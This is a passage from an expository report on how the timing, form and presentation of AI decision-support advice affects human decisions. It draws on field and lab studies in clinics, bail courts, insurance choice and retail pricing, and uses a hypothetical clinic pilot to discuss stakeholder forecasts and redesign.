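Most direct comparisons between showing advice before and after a person makes a provisional decision come from the laboratory. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reviews several from before 2025. People who had to decide provisionally before seeing the advice sometimes accepted less of it, whether it was right or wrong. Extra time helped people abandon a wrong prediction shown at the start, but it also made them more willing to drop their own first answer for a later recommendation. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice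 first answered faster and about as accurately. Participants in the time-pressure experiments were not experts, and some of the tasks were counting and spatial puzzles, so the results may not hold for a doctor with a patient.

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested late advice with real patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Twenty-one community health workers, who have a three-year diploma, examined patients and drafted a plan for each one with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A large language model then commented on the draft, and the worker could revise it. A physician independently examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which was which. The workers' plans did not affect anyone's care. The study covered 660 patients between January and May 2025.

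The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. In 95% of cases they said the feedback helped them give better care. The physicians mostly disagreed, finding an error in 64% of the drafts and in about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A labelling fault early in the study limited these ratings to about 450 patients. The share of plans that left out a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but tests that the physicians considered unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

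The results for laboratory tests were similar. After the feedback, the workers added 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infection, and found one patient with each condition. They also dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 would have been negative. In the remaining case, the model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker mistakenly deleted the test and kept the drug.

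One argument for giving advice late is that people who already have a plan will pick out the good suggestions and ignore the rest. To check this, Abaluck and colleagues had another language model classify whether each suggestion would bring the worker's plan closer to the physician's. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Effect of the suggestion on the plan | Suggestions per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
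|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from it | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

Overall, the workers followed helpful suggestions barely more often than harmful ones. They were more selective about prescriptions, where they followed 52% of the helpful suggestions and 35% of the harmful ones, than about laboratory tests, where the figures were 48% and 45%. Asking for a draft first did not give the workers the knowledge they needed to judge the advice. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard for judging the suggestions, though, and a newer model might offer fewer harmful ones.

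Every worker in the study wrote a draft before receiving feedback, so the study cannot show whether earlier advice would have worked better or worse. The workers also knew that feedback was coming, and may have drafted less carefully than usual. This order is useful in a pilot mainly because the draft records what the person would have done without advice, and every change is visible.

The measured benefit also depended on who judged the plans. Academic physicians reviewed the written notes for 59 patients, chosen mainly because the on-site physician saw serious harm or a large change between the two plans. The academics found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans. For the same patients, the on-site physicians found a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The academics may have understood long-term risks better, particularly from high blood pressure, or the on-site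 physicians may have known things about the patients that the notes left out. A pilot that relied only on expert review of records would have shown a much larger benefit.

### Form: a score, a summary or a recommendation

A risk score gives people information about a case. A recommendation also indicates how much risk is acceptable, and following it may protect them from blame if something goes wrong.

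The effects of a risk score and a recommendation are hard to separate because most tools introduce them together. Kentucky's courts introduced them at different times, and Albright (2025) used this difference to study bail decisions from 2011 to 2013 in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. The state's tool was a checklist that added up points for things like missed court dates and pending cases. Court staff could tell the judge by telephone whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law began recommending release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, while the calculation stayed the same. If judges had used the recommendation only as information about risk, they would have learned nothing new from it.

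Releases without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from 31%, among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom there was no recommendation. The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which may explain part of this rise. Albright estimates that judges had already considered it in about 80% of cases.

To better isolate the recommendation's effect, Albright compared defendants just below and just above the high-risk cut-off of 14 points. Before the law, the gap in lenient decisions at the cut-off was 6.5 percentage points, which reflected the different risk labels and a difference in past convictions. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The recommendation accounts for the additional 6.2 percentage points, or somewhat less after allowing for judges who had just started using the risk levels. Since only 16% of defendants at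 the cut-off got lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30–40%.

Albright also looked at people arrested for minor offences who had no risk factors. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 points for them too, although a judge hardly needs a checklist to see that such people are low risk. This fits the idea that the recommendation let judges share the blame for a bad outcome with the legislature. But the study did not measure the judges' motives, and they may simply have deferred to the law. A recommendation from a software company would not carry the same authority.

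The choice of cut-off matters as much as the wording. Kentucky recommended lenient bail for 90% of defendants, although judges had been granting it to only 32%. With the same risk scores, a cut-off of 4 points would have roughly matched existing practice, and a cut-off of 2 would have pushed judges towards more money bail. Whoever decides which way the design is meant to shift decisions should therefore also choose the cut-off.

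A uniform recommendation can have unequal effects. Albright (2024), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that lenient decisions rose by 17.5 points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this difference arose because judges in counties with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, so a pilot in a single county would probably have missed it.

Mastrianni and colleagues compared displays more directly, though online and with simulated patients. Thirty-five medical providers from six health systems worked through 12 short cases of injured children under time pressure and decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They had either no support, a summary of the patient's information, or the summary followed by a recommendation. The researchers simulated the AI's output and made some recommendations wrong.

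Participants made more correct decisions with the summary and recommendation than with no support. The summary alone did not produce a significant improvement. However, the two AI displays did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment does not establish that the recommendation made the difference. The recommendation may still have added a useful amount that the experiment was too small to show. If the cases were divided equally, there were about 140 responses for each display. If around 70% of them were correct, a comparison of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 15 percentage points, ignoring the fact that each person used every display.

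Recommendations are also hard to time in emergencies. Information about the patient keeps arriving, so an early recommendation may be wrong and a late one may come after the team has acted. A summary can be filled in as the information arrives. In the experiment, the recommendation appeared at the end of each case, when participants had often already made an initial decision.

### Personalised advice

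Personalised advice can save people the work of applying general information to their own case, and it can also include someone else's view of what should matter to them. Bundorf, Polyakova and Tai-Seale (2019), in *How do Humans Interact with Algorithms?*, tried to separate these effects in a trial with older Californians choosing among 22 drug insurance plans for 2017.

The researchers randomly assigned 1,185 people to three groups. The control group got a reminder and links to public resources. The second group used software that listed every plan with a quality rating and an estimate of what it would cost that person, based on the medicines in their medical record. The third group used the same software, but it also showed a score for each plan and marked the top three as "recommended for you". The score combined only the cost and rating already on the screen, so all it added was a judgement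 about how to weigh them.

In the control group, 28% of people switched plans. Personalised information alone raised this by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while information with the score and label raised it by 8 points. The difference between the two versions was significant only at the 10% level. People who saw the score and label also cut their expected costs by $94 more than the control group did. The saving with information alone was about half as large and statistically uncertain.

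It is less clear that the label steered people towards the plans it marked. The share who ended up in one of the top three plans rose by 5 to 6 points with either version, and neither rise was statistically clear. Both versions listed plans in order of score, even when the score was hidden, so everyone saw the best-scoring plans at the top. The recommendation may mainly have persuaded people that switching was worth the trouble. They still did their own search, and the share who spent more than an hour choosing rose by 8 points from 75%.

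No group saw a recommendation that was the same for everybody, so the trial cannot show how much of the effect came from personalisation and how much from being told what to choose. A pilot could separate the two by adding a group that sees a general recommendation, such as the plan with the best rating.

Only 4% of the 29,451 people invited to the trial took part. Bundorf and colleagues used medical records and neighbourhood data to predict how strongly each invited person would respond to the software, and found that the people predicted to respond most were the least likely to sign up. A pilot with volunteers may therefore understate the effect an optional tool could have on other people, who may never open it. The researchers also worried that a single scoring formula can push people with different preferences towards the same few plans.

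### Interruption, defaults and the effort of refusing

An interruption works by making people notice the advice when they can act on it. The strongest field evidence is the heart failure trial at NYU Langone, in which an alert in the chart raised prescribing much more than messages between visits did. The alert was more conspicuous, but it also appeared during the patient's visit and concerned only that patient, so the trial does not isolate the effect of interrupting. But people stop responding to interruptions. Clinicians responded to fewer than one in fifty appearances of the earlier heart failure pop-up that Blecker and colleagues tested.

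A default goes further, because the suggested action happens unless someone prevents it. In the invented clinic, the blood test could already be ticked on the order form. Defaults should help most when people agree with a suggestion but put it off. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment on automatic reordering in shops, found that managers often delayed in this way, postponing orders the system recommended, but also rushed to order when it recommended none. A default order would address the postponed orders but not the rushed ones.

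Few field studies isolate the effect of a default in decision support, so the clinic would have to measure that effect itself. It should look especially at cases where the advice is wrong, since a pre-ticked box makes a needless test as easy to order as a useful one. The share of pre-ticked tests that doctors order is also a poor guide to the effect, because the record is the same whether a doctor agreed with the test or never noticed the box.

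Designers can also make advice harder to refuse. In Kentucky, judges had to give a reason to depart from the recommendation, though a couple of words, such as "flight risk", were enough. The effect Albright measured therefore includes any influence of this small extra effort. The redesigned flu alert at NYU Langone, which required an order or a reason, reduced the number of alerts but did not clearly improve vaccination. Neither case shows how the extra effort alone affected the quality of decisions.

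In the Nigerian study, health workers could report after each patient that the model had made an error, but they then had to document it. They reported errors for only 0.5% of patients, although 10 of 18 respondents to the final survey agreed that the feedback had contained errors. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the documentation discouraged reporting. Similarly, if a clinic requires a written reason for every override, doctors might override the advice less often because complying is easier, and the clinic might wrongly conclude that the advice had improved. One safeguard is to ask for a reason in a random sample of cases, including some in which the doctor followed the advice.

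### Reference figures beside a recommendation

People may reject good advice because they are pursuing a different goal from the system's. A figure next to the recommendation can draw their attention to the intended goal, provided they can tell whether the figure is good or bad.

In a 2008 pilot at the fashion retailer Zara, a system that recommended prices for clearance sales raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) found that after the wider launch in 2010, managers followed 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the shops and 46% in countries where franchises ran them. Managers often cut prices that the system advised leaving alone.

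The managers' pay depended on revenue, but for years their weekly reports had shown stock levels and how soon each product would sell out. The new screen kept those figures prominent. The chance that a manager would reject a recommendation rose by about one percentage point for each extra week the product would take to sell out. Managers appear to have been trying to sell all the stock, while the system was designed to earn the most money, which can mean leaving some stock unsold.

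In 2011, Zara added a figure to the screen showing clearance revenue as a share of what the initial stock would have earned at full price. This had no detectable effect on how often franchise managers followed the advice. In 2012, it added the manager's own figure from the same week of the previous year. The share of recommendations that franchise managers followed then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to managers in the countries where Zara owned the shops. A manager may not know what to make of a figure of 43 alone, but can see that it is a decline from last year's 47.

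Zara made each change everywhere at once, so this was not a randomised test. The comparison group also saw the new figures, so the estimate measures only how much more the franchises responded. The franchises may also have been catching up for other reasons. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca argue that the change was more than a reminder that the system existed, because the 2011 change would also have been a reminder and had no effect. Revenue also improved between 2010 and 2013, but the study does not isolate the new screen's contribution.

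The change in adherence varied widely among the franchise managers. The quarter who had followed the advice least increased their adherence by 15 points, while the quarter who had followed it most reduced theirs by 5. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low results to be closer to average the next time. But a reference figure could also cause such differences if managers who are comfortably ahead of last year feel free to ignore the system. Last year's figure would be especially easy to beat if that year had been a bad one.

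Showing people a figure can sometimes change their decisions even without a comparison. *Information, Incentives, and Attention* reports a field experiment in another retail chain, in which Manthei, Sliwka and Vogelsang varied whether store managers received information on a profit measure and whether their pay depended on it. Each change raised profits, but combining them did not bring the extra benefit that standard theory predicts. The researchers think both changes worked by directing attention to profit. The experiment supports the explanation for Zara's result, but it does not show that such figures make people follow advice, because no system was advising these managers.

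### How large the effects are, and how far they carry

A rise of 8 points means more when few people are left to persuade or when many never saw the message. Bundorf and colleagues allow for this with a measure called the persuasion rate:

persuasion rate = effect ÷ (share who saw the message × share who would not have acted anyway).

In the insurance trial, 81% of the people offered the recommendation used the software, and 72% of the control group did not switch. The persuasion rate was therefore about 14%. The table uses the same formula for the other field studies but counts everyone assigned to a design as having seen it, so those rates are too low if some people did not.

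| Change to the design | Starting rate | Effect | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised information on insurance (Bundorf and colleagues) | 28% | +1 point | 2% |
| The same, with a score and recommendation | 28% | +8 points | 14% |
| Bail recommendation, all eligible defendants (Albright) | 31% | +15 points | 22% |
| Bail recommendation, near the cut-off | 16% | +5 to 6 points | 6–7% |
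| Heart failure messages between visits | 12% | +4 points | 4% |
| Heart failure alert in the chart | 12% | +18 points | 20% |
| Revenue figure at Zara franchises (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) | 46% | +1 point | 2% |
| The same, with last year's figure | 46% | +9.5 points | 18% |

The two designs that only added information, in the insurance trial and at Zara, had effects indistinguishable from zero. Designs that told people what to do, or gave them a way to interpret a number, had larger effects. The study by Parikh and colleagues fits this pattern, since a forecast changed cancer doctors' estimates but not their decisions. But in Green and Chen's experiment, a risk estimate without any recommendation made people more cautious about lending.

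The table covers only movement towards one stated action. It omits the Nigerian study because that study's figure, 54% of patients with a changed prescription, includes changes in every direction. Large effects in the table do not necessarily mean better decisions. The insurance trial measured savings, but Albright's estimates do not show whether the additional lenient decisions were right.

These effects can differ even within one company. At Zara, each additional price category made managers of company-owned shops 2.6 points less likely to follow the system and franchise managers 1.5 points more likely to follow it. Both groups used the same software, but the managers of company-owned shops worked together at headquarters and may have felt pressure to prove themselves, while franchise managers may have been happy to hand over a tedious task.

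The mechanisms therefore generalize across settings better than the persuasion rates do. Suppose the invented clinic, where doctors test 10 in 100 flagged patients without an alert, plans its pilot using a persuasion rate from one of these studies and treats decisions as independent. With the 20% from the heart failure alert, it would expect testing to rise to 28 in 100 and would need about 71 flagged patients in each group. It would need about 131 per group with the 14% from the insurance trial, and about 1,255 with the 4% from the heart failure messages. The clinic would do better to decide the smallest improvement that would justify the alert and choose a sample large enough to detect it.

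## What stakeholders expect and what experiments find

Makers usually decide which designs to test by asking stakeholders, the people who will use the tool, pay for it or be affected by it. At a workshop for the invented clinic, one doctor might say that pop-ups are irritating, another that the screen should state how accurate the model is, and another that busy colleagues will never notice an icon. These are different kinds of claim, though the workshop notes would probably list them all as "user requirements". The complaint about pop-ups is a preference, and the doctor can hardly be wrong about it. The request for an accuracy figure rests on a belief about what would help, which may or may not be true. The doubt about the icon is a forecast of what people will do, which a pilot can check.

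What stakeholders expect can differ from what experiments find. The health workers in the Nigerian study nearly always said the AI's feedback helped, but physicians found that the workers' plans barely improved.

### Preference and performance

People sometimes prefer one design but perform better with another. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this a preference-performance dissociation. In 1995, Andre and Wickens advised designers never to rely on preference ratings without also measuring performance.

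*Naive Realism* (Smallman and St. John, 2005) describes work on displays for the US Navy in which users preferred small, realistic 3-D pictures of ships and aircraft to flat military symbols and expected to do better with the pictures. But in tests of naming, memory and visual search, they identified the symbols more accurately. Many aircraft look alike, so realistic pictures of them do too, whereas the symbols were designed to be easy to tell apart.

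The same researchers tested tools for people who had to notice changes on a busy display. One tool let users replay recent events at high speed. Many participants expected it to help, and so did the researchers' colleagues in human factors. But people did worse with the replay than with no tool, because they missed new changes while watching old ones. Users had underrated another tool, a plain table of the important changes, but it cut response times by up to 80% and eliminated missed changes.

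Smallman and St. John explain these results by a false belief about vision. People feel that they see everything in front of them, so they trust a display that resembles the real scene. They don't notice what they overlook, so overlooking it doesn't make them like the display less. Doctors could like the clinic's icon for the same reason, since one who misses 88 out of 100 suggestions would find it unobtrusive.

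Such cases are memorable but may be unusual. *Meta-Analysis of Correlations Among Usability Measures* (Hornbæk and Law, 2007) analysed the raw data from 73 studies of computer interfaces. The correlation between users' satisfaction and how accurately or completely they did the task was 0.16, with a 95% interval from about 0.10 to 0.23. If both measures are normally distributed, the more satisfied of two users would be the more accurate one only about 55% of the time. An earlier analysis by Nielsen and Levy looks more encouraging, because users preferred the interface they performed better with in about three-quarters of the cases it took from 57 published studies.

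The two findings are compatible because Hornbæk and Law correlated individual users' scores, which are noisy, while Nielsen and Levy looked at which interface did better on average. A group's preference is therefore some evidence of which of two designs works better, but a team that always chose the preferred one would be wrong about a quarter of the time.

The timing of ratings may also matter. *The Difference of Preference versus Performance Can Differ* (2000), a conference paper, distinguishes ratings given during a task from ratings given afterwards, and cautions that the later ones may capture a lasting impression of the system without predicting performance well. Ratings from most workshops are even weaker, because they come from people who have only seen a picture of the screen.

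### Designs that make people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts automatic agreement and makes people think about the case themselves. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with online participants, who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. In one design, people had to click to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they answered before seeing it and could then revise their answer. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for it. The comparison designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong on a quarter of the questions.

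The experiment became known for the finding that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. The figures for the 199 participants analysed are less dramatic. The row for right advice is an approximation calculated from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient chosen, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
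| When the advice was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| When the advice was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1–5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1–5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| "The system was complex" (1–5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Forcing designs reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%. People rated these designs as more complex, but the small differences in trust and in wanting to use the system could be due to chance. The evidence about individuals is clearer, and those who trusted the AI more, or liked the system more, did worse when its advice was wrong. This doesn't show that liking a system causes errors, since agreeing with every suggestion may itself make the work pleasant.

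Participants weren't mistaken either if they preferred the simpler designs. Overall accuracy was the same with and without forcing, because people appear to have lost as much accuracy when the AI's advice was right as they gained when it was wrong. Forcing would be the better choice only where following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, or where the AI is wrong more often than in this experiment, and people's preferences can't show whether either condition holds.

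### Accuracy and satisfaction in meal planning

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) measured both accuracy and satisfaction in an experiment on choosing meals for people with diabetes. The 108 participants answered each of 20 questions three times, first alone, then with only the AI's suggestion, and then with the suggestion and one of six kinds of support. Eighteen people used each kind.

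Participants shown only the AI's suggestion changed many of their answers, at similar rates whether the suggestion was right or wrong. They corrected 200 of the 481 initial answers that were wrong when the AI was right (42%), and abandoned 94 of the 203 that were right when the AI was wrong (46%).

One group then saw how confident the AI was in each suggestion, next to an estimate of their own confidence. Another group had to enter their own confidence and guess the AI's.

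| | AI's confidence shown | Own confidence entered |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | Significant rise (p = 0.004) | No significant change (p = 0.674) |
| Satisfaction, before and after | 5.3 → 5.7 (p = 0.244) | 4.9 → 5.2 (p = 0.143) |

Satisfaction rose by nearly the same amount in both groups. Satisfaction ratings alone would have given a team no reason to choose the display of the AI's confidence, although that display was associated with better answers. Some people who saw the confidence figures said they were unsure whether to believe them.

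With only 18 people in each group, though, the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real rise in satisfaction. Everyone was also answering each question for the third time, so reconsidering their answers may account for part of the gain in accuracy. The p-values are for comparisons between each group's answers and its own earlier ones, so they do not establish that one display worked better than the other.

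### What people ask to be told

In the interviews for *EUCA* (2021), a framework for explaining AI to non-specialists, people said that seeing an AI system's performance figure reminded them that it could be wrong and helped them set their expectations. Almost all understood what an accuracy figure meant. One person, thinking about a self-driving car, wanted separate figures for different road and weather conditions so they would know how much to trust it on a rainy day.

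*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested displays of both kinds with 272 online participants. Participants used a few facts, such as age, education and working hours, to judge whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year. An AI model trained on Californian census data was right for 80% of these people. Some participants had no AI. The others saw the model's prediction, either alone or with one of three additions: a statement before the task that the AI was right 80% of the time, its confidence in the present case, or its accuracy on similar people.

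The researchers produced the figure for similar people by training a decision tree, a simpler model, on the first model's successes and mistakes. The tree sorted people into groups using a series of questions about them. The screen then showed the percentage of each group that the first model had classified correctly, for example 82.5%, beside its overall accuracy of 80%.

| Display | Average correct answers out of 40 |
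|---|---|
| No AI | 31.2 |
| Prediction only | 31.6 |
| Prediction and overall accuracy | 31.8 |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 33.0 |
| Prediction and accuracy on similar people | 32.6 |

Someone who always followed the AI would have got 32. Only the groups given a figure specific to each case did significantly better than the group without AI. This is to be expected, because a figure that is the same for every case can make people follow the AI more or less often, but it can't help them identify which suggestions to reject.

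The groups did not differ in how participants rated their own understanding of the AI, such as how confident they were that they knew how it made its suggestions. A team that had asked people which display made the system clearer would have missed the difference in the groups' scores.

The experiment supports only a tentative ranking of the displays. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so only the four groups with AI were randomised against one another. Participants shown the AI's accuracy on similar people got 0.8 more answers right out of 40 than those shown its overall accuracy, a gap of roughly one standard error. Those shown its confidence got 1.4 more right than those shown only its prediction, a gap of about two standard errors. Participants also learned the right answer after every decision, including ten practice cases, so they could discover that the AI was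 usually right. Doctors seldom get such feedback, and an overall accuracy figure might be more useful to someone with no other way to judge the system.

The researchers had picked the AI's eight mistakes so that the figure for the individual case was appropriately low in four and misleadingly high in the other four. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, those who saw either kind of figure were less likely to follow the AI's mistakes when the figure was low, but more likely to follow them when it was high.

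*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), by some of the same researchers, draws lessons for physicians from this experiment. Its abstract recommends showing the AI's accuracy on similar past cases and calls that figure especially valuable when the AI is wrong but confident. The experiment's results don't support that claim. When the AI was wrong but confident, people were more likely to follow it if they saw this figure than if they saw only the prediction. They were slightly less likely to follow it than if they saw a confidence score, but that difference could be chance. Also, the participants were members of the public guessing incomes. The clinic could reasonably test a pop-up that shows the model's accuracy on similar patients, but it has little basis for predicting how doctors would respond.

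Mingels and Penders (2026), in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians mostly wanted to know how to use an output and act on it within their existing routines, though what they wanted varied with their role. The AI experts put more weight on technical characteristics and performance metrics. If the experts design the screen, it may well show an overall performance figure, which made little difference to Behzad and colleagues' participants. The clinicians' request fits the field evidence that designs which tell people what to do shift decisions more than designs which only add information. But the interviews only show what these sixteen people ask for, so a pilot would still have to check whether supplying it improves any decision.

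### How well experts predict results

An experienced designer might claim to know what will work without asking users or running a pilot. Behavioural scientists have tested such claims by collecting forecasts before an experiment and comparing them with the results.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how much effort people would put into a task under 15 conditions, some of which varied the pay and others the psychological motivation. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with the setting did not predict who would forecast well. As a group, experts came closer to the actual numbers than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the conditions by effort.

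For a team choosing between designs, how the designs rank matters most. These results suggest averaging many people's forecasts and giving a famous adviser's forecast no extra weight.

Forecasters did much worse in *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (2021). A megastudy tests many ideas at once on a shared population and outcome. For this one, by Milkman and colleagues, 30 scientists working in small teams designed 54 four-week digital programmes to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. About 45% of the programmes significantly increased weekly visits, by 9% to 27%, and only 8% had a measurable effect after the four weeks. Impartial judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. According to *Habit Forming*, a news article in Inverse, they expected a programme in which people listed obstacles and planned how to overcome them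 to do well, but it was among the worst performers. One of the best offered a free audiobook available only at the gym, which the judges had doubted would help.

Noise in the results may explain part of this failure. *Social experiments and the often-neglected role of theory* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, agrees that researchers had overestimated the effects, but adds that the evidence on individual programmes was mixed because small effects are hard to detect even in a study of this size. If the sample were split evenly, each programme would have only about 1,100 people. If chance accounted for half of the variation in the measured effects, even perfect forecasts of the true effects would have had a correlation of only 0.71 with the results.

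The results of one experiment were also easier to predict than those of the other. Most people would guess correctly that higher pay leads to more effort. The effects of the gym programmes were harder to predict because the programmes competed with everything else in people's lives and many differed only in detail. Choosing between two wordings of an alert is probably more like comparing the gym programmes, though neither experiment involved professionals receiving advice.

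### Measuring the gap in a pilot

Teams can measure how far their stakeholders' expectations are from the results by collecting numerical forecasts before the pilot. Each forecaster should see the actual screens and know exactly what the team will count. The clinic could tell forecasters that, without an alert, doctors test 10 in 100 flagged patients within seven days, and ask how many the doctors would test with each design. The team could then compare an answer such as "25 in 100" with the pilot's result, which it couldn't do with "It should work well".

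Forecasters should answer alone, before any discussion, because averaging their forecasts improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. The team should ask in separate questions how much they like each design and whether it would help them, so it can later check which answers, if any, matched the results. It should also ask about any harm it is watching for, such as fewer tests among unflagged patients. Doctors who will take part in the pilot should not forecast, since predicting that a design will fail might change how they use it. The team then stores the forecasts where nobody can edit them.

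Suppose 20 doctors and managers from other practices forecast the effects of four designs. The pilot then randomises 200 flagged patients to each design and 200 to no alert. The table gives the extra tests per 100 flagged patients.

| Design | Average forecast | Pilot result | Forecast minus result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon | +15 | +1 | +14 |
| Pop-up | +10 | +25 | −15 |
| Pop-up that also states the model's accuracy | +20 | +26 | −6 |
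| Risk as a percentage, with no suggestion | +12 | −3 | +15 |

The forecasters expected every design to increase testing, and three of the four results are positive. But if decisions are independent, the 95% intervals extend 5 to 8 points on either side of each result, so the pilot confirms an increase only for the two pop-ups. The icon and the percentage could each have increased or reduced testing, so the icon's positive result is too uncertain to count as a correct forecast.

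The forecasts of effect size missed by 12.5 points on average, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. This was barely better than predicting no effect for every design, which would have missed by 13.75 points. Chance explains little of the error, since a forecaster who knew the true effects would still have missed by about 3 points. When the signs of the errors are kept, the average is only +2 points, because the forecasters overestimated two designs about as much as they underestimated the others. A team that looked only at this figure would think the forecasters were well calibrated.

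The four designs form six pairs, and the forecasters ranked the better design first in four of them. But in two of those four, the designs were too close for the pilot to separate. Without these two pairs, the forecasters ranked two out of four correctly, which is what guessing would achieve on average.

The pattern of the forecasters' errors is more useful than their scores. They overrated the displays that a doctor has to notice or interpret, and underrated the plain pop-up. They may have judged each screen as if the doctor had already read it, as they themselves had. They also expected the accuracy statement to add 10 tests per 100 patients, but the measured difference between the two pop-ups was 1, give or take about 9. The forecast gain is therefore at the edge of what the pilot can rule out.

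Four designs are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill. A person guessing at random would pick the best design a quarter of the time, so the clinic would need several rounds to tell whether its nurses forecast better than its managers. Asking each person for a range that they are 80% sure contains the result gives a little more information. If far fewer than 80% of the ranges contain the result, people are overconfident, though one surprising result can fall outside everyone's range for that design.

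Forecasts can also help the clinic choose which designs to pilot. If nearly everyone expects two wordings to differ by one test in 100, a small pilot has little chance of finding a difference. Wide disagreement among forecasters is a better reason to run one. The clinic should still include at least one design that most forecasters doubt, given how the audiobook did.

### What stakeholders know that a short experiment misses

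None of this makes interviews a poor substitute for experiments, because some of what stakeholders know is not a forecast at all.

Stakeholders can say what the tool should achieve. Dove, Balestra and colleagues (2020), in *Good for the Many or Best for the Few?*, asked 1,589 people online to choose between two kinds of advice that an app might give. In one version, the app could show drivers hurrying to an airport either a roundabout route that gave a 90% chance of catching the flight but that only 15% of users would follow, or a direct-looking route that gave a 15% chance and that 90% would follow. Either way, 13.5 users in 100 would follow the advice and catch their flight. (Users who didn't follow the advice had a 1% chance, which hardly alters the comparison.) An experiment that counted caught flights would find the designs almost equal. Participants still tended to favour the advice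 that worked better for those who followed it, though how strongly depended on whether the subject was travel, investment, running or health. They were expressing a view about what an adviser owes people, which no measurement of effects could prove right or wrong. The people responsible for the clinic face a similar choice if a strict recommendation helps a few patients a lot and a mild one helps many a little.

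Stakeholders also know the constraints a design has to work under. A nurse may know that the laboratory stops collecting samples at four o'clock, so a pop-up in a late appointment would prompt an order nobody can carry out. The clinicians in Mingels and Penders' study said they had little legal or organisational support for dealing with errors when they used AI. That lack of support might determine whether doctors dare to follow or reject the advice, but a replay with no real patients would not expose it.

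Doctors' dislike of a design can matter even when the design works. During a pilot they have to put up with the pop-up, but over a year they might persuade the clinic to switch it off, or learn to dismiss it without reading. If a doctor says "we'll all hate this by the summer", a good result from a four-week pilot doesn't refute that forecast, because the pilot doesn't cover that period. The clinic could write the forecast down with the others and check it later.

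Experienced staff may also remember failures too rare to appear in a pilot. A failure that doesn't occur in 200 pop-ups could still affect up to about 1.5% of pop-ups overall. A doctor might recall patients whose blood sugar rose for a few weeks because they were taking steroids, and warn that the model will flag such patients as diabetic. The clinic can easily test that warning by adding several of these patients to a replay and checking whether doctors who see the pop-up notice the steroids.

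## Revising a design between rounds

A design that fails to change decisions may need only a small fix, but its designers first have to find out where it fails. They then change it, test the new version on new cases, and repeat until the design works or they give up on it. They freeze the design before the trial so that everyone in it uses the same tool.

### Finding the point of failure

A doctor may never see the output, may see it without reading it, may read and reject it, or may accept it when it is too late to act. All of these lower the take rate, but they need different repairs. The invented clinic could distinguish them like this:

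| Failure | What to check | Change to test |
|---|---|---|
| Not seen | Whether the suggestion opened on the screen | Move it, or make it interrupt |
| Not read | How many doctors close it within a second or two | Shorten the text, or show fewer alerts |
| Read and rejected | Doctors' reasons, and an expert review of rejected advice | Raise the threshold if the advice is poor; show the evidence if it is sound |
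| Accepted too late | When the alert appeared and when the doctor placed orders | Run the model earlier or faster |

It usually makes sense to start with the step where the most suggestions are lost. With the icon, doctors see only 12 of every 100 suggestions and order one extra test. New wording that tripled the extra tests would still produce only three per 100 flagged patients, compared with 25 for the pop-up.

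Logs cannot show what a doctor was thinking, so the clinic should also watch a few doctors at work and talk to them. The NYU Langone team rewrote its flu alert, which had no measurable effect, before learning that nurses were dismissing the alert because they thought it would not come back.

If the clinic changes an alert's wording and timing together and testing rises, it won't know which change to keep. One change may even do harm that the other hides. Changing one thing at a time avoids this, but it's only necessary when a change's effect is uncertain. If an alert recommends a test that the laboratory doesn't offer, the clinic should simply fix the alert and record the date.

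### AI Consult: advice on request

Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, went through many such rounds with AI Consult, a tool that uses a large language model to check clinicians' work. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), who work for Penda, the Nairobi county government and OpenAI, describe the tool's development in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. OpenAI makes the model and paid for the study.

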